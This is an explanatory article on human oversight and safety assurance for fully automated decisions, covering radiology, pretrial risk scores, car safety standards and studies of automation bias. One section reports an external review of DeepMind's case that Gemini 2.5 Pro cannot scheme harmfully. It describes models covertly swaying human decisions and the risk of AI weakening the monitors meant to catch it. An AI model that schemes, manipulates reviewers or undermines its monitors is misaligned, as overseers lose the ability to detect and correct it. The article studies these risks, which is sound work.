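# Human oversight and safety assurance for fully automated decisions with no human reviewer

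## What a decision without a human reviewer is, and how safety is normally argued

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as whether a scan shows disease, whether a claimant receives a benefit, or when a car should brake. Usually a person reviews the software's output before it takes effect. In some systems nobody does, and engineers, doctors and lawyers disagree about how that affects the argument that the system is safe.

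A hospital can use software that tells a radiologist how likely it is that a chest X-ray contains an abnormality. The radiologist reads the film, agrees or disagrees, and signs the report. The hospital can also let the software issue the reports itself for films it classes as normal, so that no radiologist sees them. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) uses these two arrangements to distinguish assistive from autonomous medical AI. Regulators have already approved autonomous products. ChestLink is approved in the European Union for reporting normal chest X-rays, and LumineticsCore is approved in the United States for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina.

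The same model may read the same patient's film in both arrangements, but a mistake has different consequences in each. Suppose the software scores a film with a small tumour as normal. If the score is advice, it goes to a radiologist who has the film on the screen. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* notes that, in the view of most legal experts, the radiologist remains responsible for the final decision. If the score is final, it becomes the report, the patient's own doctor reads "normal", and the tumour goes unnoticed until symptoms or another scan reveal it. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, an online handbook, makes a similar point about software that submits insurance requests for a hospital: the error reaches another organisation's system before anyone looks, so the hospital needs to measure the delay between the act and its discovery.

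### Who does what, and when

A fully automated decision takes effect without a reviewer, meaning a person who examines the individual output beforehand and has the power to change it. In decision support, the system advises a person, who then decides. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) describes decisions made without human involvement as "based solely on automated processing", and courts have had to work out what "solely" covers.

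The same product can make some decisions alone and leave others to a human reviewer. In *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024), van Kolfschooten describes diagnostic software that sorts images into positive and negative and shows a professional only the borderline ones. The clear cases are then fully automated decisions, so the term applies to individual decisions rather than to the software as a whole. Delegation criteria are the rules that determine whether a case goes to the machine alone, to a person alone, or to both.

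A decision is still fully automated if a human reviews it only after it takes effect. In Utah, a pilot programme lets an AI service renew prescriptions, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes three stages in its design. At first, a physician checks the renewal before the prescription goes out. In the second stage, a physician checks it afterwards. In the third, the system works alone unless its own rules require it to call a clinician. Checking afterwards, known as retrospective review, can uncover a pattern of errors and protect the next patient, but the current patient may already have taken the pills.

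Much of the literature describes these roles in terms of a loop. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop watches and can intervene, and a human over the loop sets the rules and reviews overall results. The EU's ethics guidelines use "human in command" for much the same role as human over the loop, as In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* explains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says each position has a known weakness. Approving every case is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, people who watch become less vigilant over time, and people who review overall results notice harm to an individual late. Rubber-stamping is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

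In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Baum and Laux argue that being in the loop differs in kind from being on the loop. The process can't produce a decision without the person in the loop, while the person on the loop is outside the normal process and can correct its results. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor altogether. A robot's control circuit is a loop because signals travel from sensors to a controller and instructions travel back, but a decision about a loan or a scan has no such return path. They fear that people find the phrase "human in the loop" reassuring even though it doesn't specify what the human does. They would have designers ask other questions instead, such as whether the machine waits for an instruction or acts unless somebody stops it. If an X-ray report goes out at five o'clock unless a radiologist stops it, and nobody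 has looked at the X-ray, the decision is fully automated.

Even without a human reviewer, people still choose the training data, authorise the system's use, set the threshold for "normal" and check the monthly figures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes four layers of oversight for a radiology department: a radiologist overrides a wrong output, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across cases, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. If no radiologist reviews the individual films, the other three layers remain. The open question is whether they can make up for the missing review of individual outputs.

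### The assurance case

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The definition rules out only unacceptable risk because some risk, called residual risk, always remains after all safeguards are taken into account. Somebody has to judge whether the people exposed to this risk should have to bear it.

An assurance case, or safety case, is the usual way to open that judgement to challenge. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear operators adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the offshore oil and railway industries followed after their own disasters. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces this history to a change in regulation,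 in which regulators stopped prescribing methods and instead set goals, requiring operators to show how they met them.

They also give a simple example. A satellite carries a neural network that searches its images for wildfires and sends the position of any fire to a ground station, which can pass the warning to the emergency services.

- **Claim.** The alert service is acceptably safe for directing fire crews in a given region.
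- **Argument.** Two things could go badly wrong: the services could miss a fire, or they could drive to a fire that does not exist while a real one burns. The service is safe enough if it keeps both hazards within set bounds. It must place a fire within 200 metres of its true location, inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start, identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures, and raise false alarms no more often than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.
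- **Evidence.** Each bound calls for test results, for instance on images where investigators know independently where the fires were. The engineers also need grounds for believing that their list of hazards is complete.
- **Doubt.** The 95% covers only fires that the instrument captures. If thick cloud hides a fire from the instrument, the detection rate can look excellent while the crews stay at the station.

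Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim. For example, the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. Engineers can answer a defeater by narrowing the claim, by adding a safeguard such as a ground sensor, or by recording the gap as residual risk and asking whether it is tolerable.

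In the same kind of case for the chest X-ray software, the argument depends on whether a radiologist reads every film. If one does, the case can rest on the claim that a missed tumour will seldom reach the patient, because the software and the radiologist would both have to miss it. Without the radiologist, that part of the argument has to rest on the software's own miss rate or on some other safeguard. Even the argument from two readers has a defeater, because a blurred image may mislead both of them. That would be a common-cause failure, in which a single fault or blind spot defeats several safeguards at once.

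Assurance cases have critics. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the method can become a paperwork exercise, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, and that there is no robust evidence that it works as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted it largely because it seems sensible. Its value for fully automated decisions is more modest, in that the people who remove a reviewer have to write down what they were relying on that reviewer to do.

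Governance frameworks also set out who must write the safety case, who keeps it current and who can stop the system. The clinical safety standards of England's National Health Service (NHS), for example, require a log of hazards, a safety case and monitoring after deployment. The EU's AI Act goes further and names human oversight as a safeguard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the Act as making effective human oversight a primary way of reducing risk, including the ability to override or reverse the system's output.

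Explainability is the degree to which people can obtain a true and usable account of why a system produced an output. Explainability frameworks add such accounts to the safety evidence. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes filing them in the NHS's existing safety documents, and works through a simulated warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An analysis of the whole model shows that it relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The safety team logs that as a hazard and the developers retrain the model. This step needs no clinician at the bedside, but another presumes one, because it asks clinicians to confirm that they can interpret and use the explanations. Gigiu treats all such evidence as support for testing, not a replacement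 for it, and nobody has yet tried the framework in a working NHS service.

### Three families of decision

**Judgements about a person's rights or income** include decisions on benefit claims, credit scores and the suspension of a worker's account. There is normally time for a person to review the decision, so an organisation that drops the reviewer does it for cost, speed or consistency. The correct decision depends on rules and on facts that the person affected often knows better than the organisation, so a wrong decision can look sound in the data. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which automated the detection and collection of welfare debts, pursued many people for money they did not owe. Repayment can undo part of such harm, provided the person finds out, objects and gets a hearing.

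**Clinical decisions** differ because they can directly affect the patient's body, health and life, as van Kolfschooten stresses, and compensation cannot undo the harm of a missed cancer. Many clinical outputs can be checked against a biopsy or a later scan, so developers can measure how often the system is wrong. An error rate helps show whether a system can recognise a normal scan, but it cannot resolve a conflict between a patient's wishes and the risk of harm. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) describes such a conflict in a hypothetical case. An AI agent is in charge of a 67-year-old with metastatic pancreatic cancer who has exhausted two lines of treatment and wants aggressive therapy whatever the odds. If the agent recommends palliative care, it overrides the patient's wish. If it gives the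 therapy, the toxic effects may hasten death.

**Fast physical or financial control** covers driverless cars, drones that steady themselves in wind and programs that send orders to a stock exchange. Nobody could review each output, because the next one follows within a fraction of a second. The machine has replaced an operator, and a human supervisor can at best be on the loop. Much of the safety argument therefore rests on the system's operating limits and on what it does outside them. Operating limits are the stated conditions within which a system may act by itself, known for vehicles as the operational design domain.

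Some systems belong to more than one family. One of van Kolfschooten's examples is an insulin pump that learns its wearer's habits and doses accordingly. It makes clinical decisions too quickly for a doctor to approve them.

### The dispute

One view is that a safety framework built around a human decision-maker loses a premise when no human reviews the decision. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues observe that the partial automation of tasks such as diagnosis and driving has so far assumed human oversight as a central means of reducing risk. Handing the whole task to AI, they add, challenges engineering standards that presuppose close control of a system and its surroundings. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) makes the narrower point that there is no longer a suitably qualified person to rely on when something unusual happens. In medicine, the US Food and Drug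 Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, as Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician in the loop*. On this view, a safety case for decision support needs more than a small edit before it can cover autonomous use, because staff training, the design of explanations and the assignment of responsibility all assumed that someone would read the outputs.

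The other side holds that safety has always been a property of the whole system and can be argued for without reviewing every case. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue that established safety principles still apply to autonomous systems, though engineers must supplement the methods. Their precedent is London's Docklands Light Railway, an autonomous system whose safety owes much to signalling and to barriers that keep people off the tracks. *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* cites two medical precedents, the apps Rejoyn, for symptoms of depression, and reSET-O, for opioid use disorder. A clinician prescribes them, and patients then use them largely without clinical monitoring. The legal scholar Nicholson Price wants regulators eventually to evaluate medical AI as an independent tool that can work without constant supervision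 by clinicians, according to a summary of his proposals in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

These precedents show that a system can be safe without case-by-case review. They are weaker evidence for a chatbot or for driving on a city street, because each operates within tight bounds, such as a controlled track or a fixed treatment protocol. McDermid and colleagues make the same point about public roads, where the surroundings change constantly and nobody can fully specify the task in advance. *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* makes a similar distinction between apps. It accepts fixed-protocol apps without supervision but, for the near term, keeps open-ended generative ones within clinician-managed care.

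The two sides also agree on more than their slogans suggest. Habli and McDermid are co-authors of both *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* and *The Safety of Autonomy*, and the two papers agree that a safety case must cover the whole system and that autonomy requires additional methods. The remaining dispute is whether a good enough substitute for the reviewer exists yet for a particular decision. That depends partly on how much safety the reviewer provided. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call it a fragile assumption that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. If they are right, some systems with a reviewer were never as safe as their assurance cases claimed, and removing the reviewer reduces safety less than the lost-premise argument implies.

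## What the human reviewer contributes to a safety argument

A safety argument may rely on a human reviewer for up to six jobs: catching errors, supplying context that the system lacks, stopping an action, giving reasons, taking responsibility, and reporting errors to the developers. A radiologist who reads a film and signs the report may do several of these at once, so a hospital that finds another way to do one job can easily overlook the rest. Each job supports a different claim in the safety case, and if the hospital removes the radiologist and changes nothing else, those claims fail in different ways.

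The reviewer's most familiar job is catching errors. Without a radiologist checking the scans, every tumour the software misses becomes a wrong report. The software is as accurate as before, but the safety case now understates the residual risk.

A reviewer also knows things that never reach the software. Habli and colleagues give the example of intravenous drugs in intensive care. A nurse normally needs a written prescription before giving the drug, but in an emergency a doctor may write the prescription after telling the nurse to go ahead. Software that cannot proceed without an electronic prescription would delay the treatment. A safety case for decision support can leave such exceptions to the staff. If the decision is fully automated, developers must find the exceptions and provide for them before they can claim that the system handles the situations it will meet. Hawkins, Alexander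 and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that, because traditional systems often rely on an operator to deal with the unexpected, developers of autonomous systems must analyse the surroundings more systematically.

Spotting an error helps only if someone can still stop the action. Hawkins and colleagues consider an autonomous insulin pump that cuts a patient's infusion during a spike in blood sugar. The patient's blood sugar may then rise to a harmful level, and the patient may die if no clinician notices. A clinician who notices and restores the infusion can limit the harm. If the safety case rated the hazard's severity on the assumption that someone would step in, that rating becomes too low when the person is removed.

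Reviewers can give reasons for a decision to the people it affects, which supports the claim that those people can understand and challenge it. Software can produce explanations too, but Habli and colleagues require them to be meaningful to their intended recipients. Suppose a hospital has shown that radiologists can use a coloured overlay marking the suspicious part of a film. If no radiologist sees the overlay, that evidence is no longer relevant, and it doesn't show that the patient or the family doctor could use the overlay.

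Removing the reviewer shifts responsibility to someone else. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, generalises a principle from British nuclear regulation that the people who make a decision should understand its risks well enough to decide validly and to accept responsibility. A radiologist can do that for one patient, but the manager who authorises automatic reports has to do it for thousands at once, without knowing which of them the software will fail. Bloomfield warns that people tend to think they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. The proposed remedy, still at the research stage, is for each participant to write down what they understand so that others can challenge it.

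Finally, developers learn from reviewers' corrections where a system goes wrong. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a decision-support tool for diagnosing prostate cancer whose use revealed hazards the designers had not foreseen. In one, the tool correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue on its map. A count of right and wrong classifications would include that case as a success. If nobody looks at the maps, the claim that developers will learn of such problems needs other support, such as an audit of a sample of cases.

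### When review adds errors

Reviewers make mistakes of their own, so review can raise the error rate as well as lower it. Suppose a share *e* of the system's outputs is wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong outputs and spoils a share *f* of the correct ones by overruling them. The error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Here *e*(1 − *d*) is the share of outputs where the system was wrong and the reviewer did not correct it, and (1 − *e*)*f* is the share where the reviewer introduced an error. The table applies the formula to 10,000 outputs, with a reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong ones and introduces errors into 1% of the correct ones.

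| | System wrong in 2% of cases | System wrong in 0.5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 200 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 120 | 30 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 98 | about 100 |
| Wrong after review | 178 (1.78%) | about 120 (1.2%) |

The same reviewer slightly improves the weaker system but more than doubles the error rate of the stronger one. Review reduces errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently, if *e* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*). For this reviewer, the break-even software error rate is about 1.6%. Below that rate, the reviewer adds more errors than they remove, even though their skill has not changed.

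The percentages are illustrative. In practice, *d* has to be measured on the errors that this particular system makes. Because of common-cause failures, a radiologist who finds 60% of tumours working alone may find far fewer of those the software misses.

The formula also counts every error as equally bad. Suppose the stronger system's errors are all missed tumours and the reviewer's are all false alarms, each of which sends a healthy patient for another scan. In 10,000 films, the reviewer then prevents 30 missed tumours and causes about 100 unnecessary scans. Total errors rise from 50 to about 120, but the hospital should still keep the reviewer if it considers a missed tumour more than about 3.3 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan, as most hospitals surely would.

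A reviewer can also reduce the number of errors but increase the total harm. Suppose that the weaker system's 200 errors are all false alarms. The reviewer corrects 120 of them but also changes 98 correct outputs to wrong ones, dismissing 10 real tumours as normal and raising 88 new false alarms. Total errors fall from 200 to 178, but the hospital avoids only 32 unnecessary scans and misses 10 tumours. A safety case therefore needs *d* and *f* for each kind of error, and a judgement of how much harm each kind does.

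### Controllability in the car-safety standard

Car engineers have a formal way of giving credit for a person who can step in. ISO 26262 is the international standard for hazards that arise when a road vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Its third part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers the hazard analysis, in which engineers score each hazard on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
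- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). It measures how well the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time. They include the driver, the passengers and people near the vehicle.

Together the scores give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorously engineers must guard against the malfunction. D is the most demanding level and A the least. Below A, the letters QM mean that ordinary quality management is enough. For hazards of the highest severity, S3, the standard assigns these levels:

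| Exposure | C1: simply controllable | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2: low | QM | A | B |
| E3: medium | A | B | C |
| E4: high | B | C | D |

If a steering fault could kill someone in a common driving situation, the safety integrity level is B when almost any driver could correct the fault and D when nobody could. The fault is the same in both cases, but without a driver to correct it, engineers must do more to prevent or contain it.

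Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) report that the standard gives no clear guidance on scoring controllability for vehicles that need no driver. Some of these vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. In their study for the US road-safety agency, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, they therefore gave the worst score, C3, to systems at Levels 4 and 5, the two highest levels of driving automation. They also did not assume that another part of the vehicle would contain the failure, because no rule required such a part.

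A driver's presence doesn't guarantee a better score. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over at once. Brewer and colleagues cite simulator experiments in which drivers took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake after less than an hour of automated driving. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 42 metres in 1.5 seconds. Other studies suggest that a driver's attention may take around ten seconds to return to the road. The analysts therefore assessed Level 2 separately for engaged and disengaged drivers, and warned that disengagement can raise the ASIL. In its safety case, a hospital could likewise calculate the risk separately for an attentive radiologist and for one who approves nearly everything.

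Removing the driver doesn't always lead to the worst score, because other people may be able to avoid the harm. In *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) analysed an unmanned truck that follows road workers along the hard shoulder of German motorways at no more than 12 kilometres an hour. With nobody on board, controllability depends on the surrounding traffic. The most serious danger was that the truck would steer into the motorway lane, and the requirement to prevent this was originally rated D. The engineers then limited how sharply the truck could steer. Any drift into the lane would now be slow enough for other drivers to react, so the rating for keeping the truck on the hard shoulder fell to B.

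The D rating moved instead to the steering limit, which now had to work with the highest reliability. The team also dropped a plan to let the truck drive around obstacles in the motorway lane, because it was too difficult for the project's resources. The added safeguard and the smaller task both made up for the missing driver. The severity and controllability scores relied entirely on expert judgement, which Stolte and colleagues regard as a weakness for vehicles with wider tasks. Monkhouse likewise reports, in a doctoral thesis on automated driving, that practitioners at a workshop identified a need to re-examine controllability where people and machines share control.

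### Where the York methods assume oversight

Researchers at the University of York have developed three connected methods for building safety cases. The methods cover different parts of a system and make different assumptions about people. AMLAS, which Paterson and colleagues present, covers a single machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the scope of the case, the safety requirements, the data, and the model's training, verification and deployment. The central claim is that the component meets the safety requirements that engineers have allocated to it. AMLAS explicitly assumes that the wider safety process identified those requirements correctly.

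Their worked example is a car's stop-sign detector. Engineers first decide how many missed signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then allow for the number of video frames in which each sign appears and the distance the car needs to stop. From this they conclude that the detector must find a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. No one reviews the detections, and the safety argument doesn't depend on such a review.

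In other systems, the requirement may depend on a reviewer without stating it. Suppose a hospital will tolerate missed tumours in 0.2% of its reports and expects radiologists to catch 60% of the software's misses. It can then allow the software to miss tumours in 0.5% of films, because 40% of 0.5% is 0.2%. If the hospital later stops using radiologists, the software still meets its requirement and the test results in the AMLAS argument remain valid, but patients face two and a half times the risk that the hospital meant to tolerate. Further testing of the model against that requirement won't reveal the error, because the error is in the assumption behind the requirement.

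SACE, the method in Hawkins and colleagues' guidance, covers the autonomous system as a whole and does not presuppose a reviewer. Analysts list the decisions the system makes. For each one, they compare the true state of the world, the state the system has registered and the actions open to it. For the X-ray software, one dangerous combination would be that the patient has a tumour but the software registers none and issues a normal report. The developers must then specify how the system will keep such a scenario acceptably safe. A separate stage covers operation outside the system's limits. SACE also allows a person to share responsibility for the task if the developers define who does what.

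SACE takes its definition of "sufficiently safe" from elsewhere and covers only work done before deployment. An organisation that relied on reviewers to report errors during use would have to replace them in its separate process for managing safety in operation.

The BIG argument, from Habli and colleagues, places these technical arguments beneath an ethical one. It lists meaningful human oversight among the possible controls on risk, alongside redundancy, diversity and monitoring. A fully automated system can therefore have a BIG safety case if other controls reduce its risk enough. In decision support, where the safety case relies on people, Habli and colleagues want evidence that they are free to use their own judgement. Staff who fear the consequences of contradicting the software provide less protection than the safety case claims.

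### The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case can depend heavily on human oversight while containing little evidence that the oversight works. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a case that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025. That case was meant to show that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used internally, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

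DeepMind argued that, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have basic situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of its own circumstances. Tests then indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. DeepMind set the stealth requirement so high because of human oversight. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

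Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case has not established its conclusion. The second attacks unjustified reliance on human oversight, on five grounds:

1. **The oversight is unspecified.** The safety case doesn't define who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how quickly anyone can intervene or how they would shut the model down.
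2. **The human comparison lacks evidence.** Serious harm has occurred under ordinary oversight. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.
3. **AI systems differ from employees.** They can work faster and produce more than people can realistically check. Many copies of one model can also share the same fault.
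4. **Oversight is likely to weaken in practice.** Companies save money by checking less, and people check less as they come to trust a system.
5. **Human reviewers fail in predictable ways.** They suffer from automation bias, tiredness from repeated alerts and time pressure, and a model's outputs can manipulate them. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

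The reviewers add that AI may help write the software that monitors later AI systems. A fault in the model could then weaken the safeguard meant to catch it.

The reviewers set their own threshold for severe harm at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Among the historical examples, Knight Capital's loss falls below this threshold, while the CrowdStrike failure, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more, exceeds it. Both were accidents, so they provide little evidence of how well oversight catches deliberate deception. But they show that a change can pass through ordinary controls and cause great damage without any stealth, which undermines the broad premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm.

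Barrett and colleagues argue that the safety case fails to rule out such harm, not that Gemini would cause it. DeepMind itself had listed several of the weaknesses, including the speed of AI systems and the commercial pressure to check less. The reviewers had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the case to approve deployment or had published it as exploratory research. The difference matters because a research paper may acceptably have gaps that would be serious in a deployment decision.

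Their analysis also divides "human oversight" into three jobs. One person sets the model's task, another examines its outputs or alerts, and a third has the authority to block an action or take the system offline. A safety case has to show that each person can do their job. To repair this safety case, the reviewers recommend evidence of how well human reviewers and automated monitors perform under realistic conditions, including attempts to deceive them, and evidence that the layers of oversight do not share the same weaknesses. For a hospital or benefits office that relies on case-by-case review, the equivalent evidence would be values of *d* and *f* measured from its own staff, working at their normal pace on the system's real errors.

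## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Researchers have measured, mostly in experiments, how often people correct a machine's wrong outputs and how often they replace its right ones with wrong ones. One of the starkest results comes from a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists then chose the correct rating. The last column of the table applies those figures to 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a wrong suggestion.

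| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied error rate over 40 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have been wrong on 30% of the films. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, by about one percentage point. The calculation counts every wrong category equally, including those one step away from the right one, so it doesn't measure how many cancers the radiologists would have missed.

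The study has other limits. The researchers supplied the suggestions, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, and few hospitals would buy a product that was wrong on 12 of 40 films. The study also compares good advice with bad advice, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from films that the radiologists would have misread with no advice.

The pattern also appears outside mammography. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for ultrasound specialists, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases. Five radiology societies note in a joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*,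 that recent studies cast doubt on whether a human reader and an AI tool will catch each other's errors.

There is less evidence on newer models. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that generative models' fluent, confident prose may make automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly. A 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gives radiology residents risk estimates from a language model, some of them wrong. It counts any answer that matches a wrong estimate as automation bias. A resident might have made the same mistake alone, so this kind of count overstates the bias unless researchers compare it with unaided readings.

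### Risk scores before trial

Many American courts use risk scores to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built a similar score from the records of 47,141 defendants. It uses a defendant's age, type of offence and criminal history. About 67% of the time, it ranks a defendant who broke the terms of release as riskier than one who complied. This accuracy is typical of the scores courts use.

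Green and Chen then recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Some participants saw the risk score and others did not. With a threshold of 50% for flagging a defendant, participants without the score wrongly flagged 17.7% of the defendants who complied. Participants with the score flagged 14.8%, and the score alone flagged 10.1%. The score helped participants, but they would have done better by copying it. Fewer than a quarter of those who saw the score made better predictions than it did.

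Participants also couldn't tell when to trust the score. Their ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases, and those most confident in their own predictions tended to perform worse. They raised the estimated risk above the score more often for Black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white defendants (22%). Green and Chen attribute much of this difference to participants double counting prior arrests, which the score already included and which were more common among the Black defendants.

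In a second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways to help people judge and use a risk score, with 1,156 people predicting pretrial outcomes and 732 predicting loan defaults. One group learned the true outcome after every prediction. Another saw which facts had pushed the score up or down. A third predicted first, then saw the score and could revise its prediction. This third arrangement gave the most accurate predictions in both settings, but participants could not judge the score's accuracy, or adjust their reliance on it accordingly, under any of the arrangements.

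These results are partly dated, since both experiments took place in 2018 and 2019 and used simple statistical models. They also tested only part of what a judge does. The participants were laypeople, and the profiles they saw contained only the facts the score had already used, plus race and gender, so they could not contribute other knowledge that the score lacked.

Judges have more information and authority, and some use both to disregard the score. Green and Chen cite a study of Kentucky, which made risk scores mandatory in pretrial decisions in 2011. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. The share who were actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. Judges often overruled the tool, but we can't tell how many of those decisions were mistakes, because nobody observes what a detained defendant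 would have done if released.

### Professionals and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested working professionals on a different kind of error in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" ones used both and gave higher grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans.

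In one experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. A third worked alone, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third had advice from a generic, discriminatory model. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Despite this warning, participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Staff working alone somewhat favoured women, while those advised by the generic model discriminated against women.

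Yet these reviewers often rejected the system's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences, and its advice did not reduce bias by nationality. Reviewers can thus ignore much of a system's good advice and still be influenced by its bias.

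Participants' pay may explain some of this. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well but nothing extra for being fair, and most would have earned more by following either model completely. But the incentive resembles one many staff face at work. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

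### Results across a hundred experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the pooled results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. A value of 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

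People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI, by 0.46 over people alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

One of the pooled studies illustrates the difference with two tasks that used the same design and on which the AI was right 73% of the time. People alone identified 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly and reached 69% with the AI's help, so involving them raised the error rate from the AI's 27% to 31%. For pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and reached 90% with the AI's help, which cut the error rate from 27% to 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.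 If so, reviewers are least reliable on tasks where the AI is more accurate than they are.

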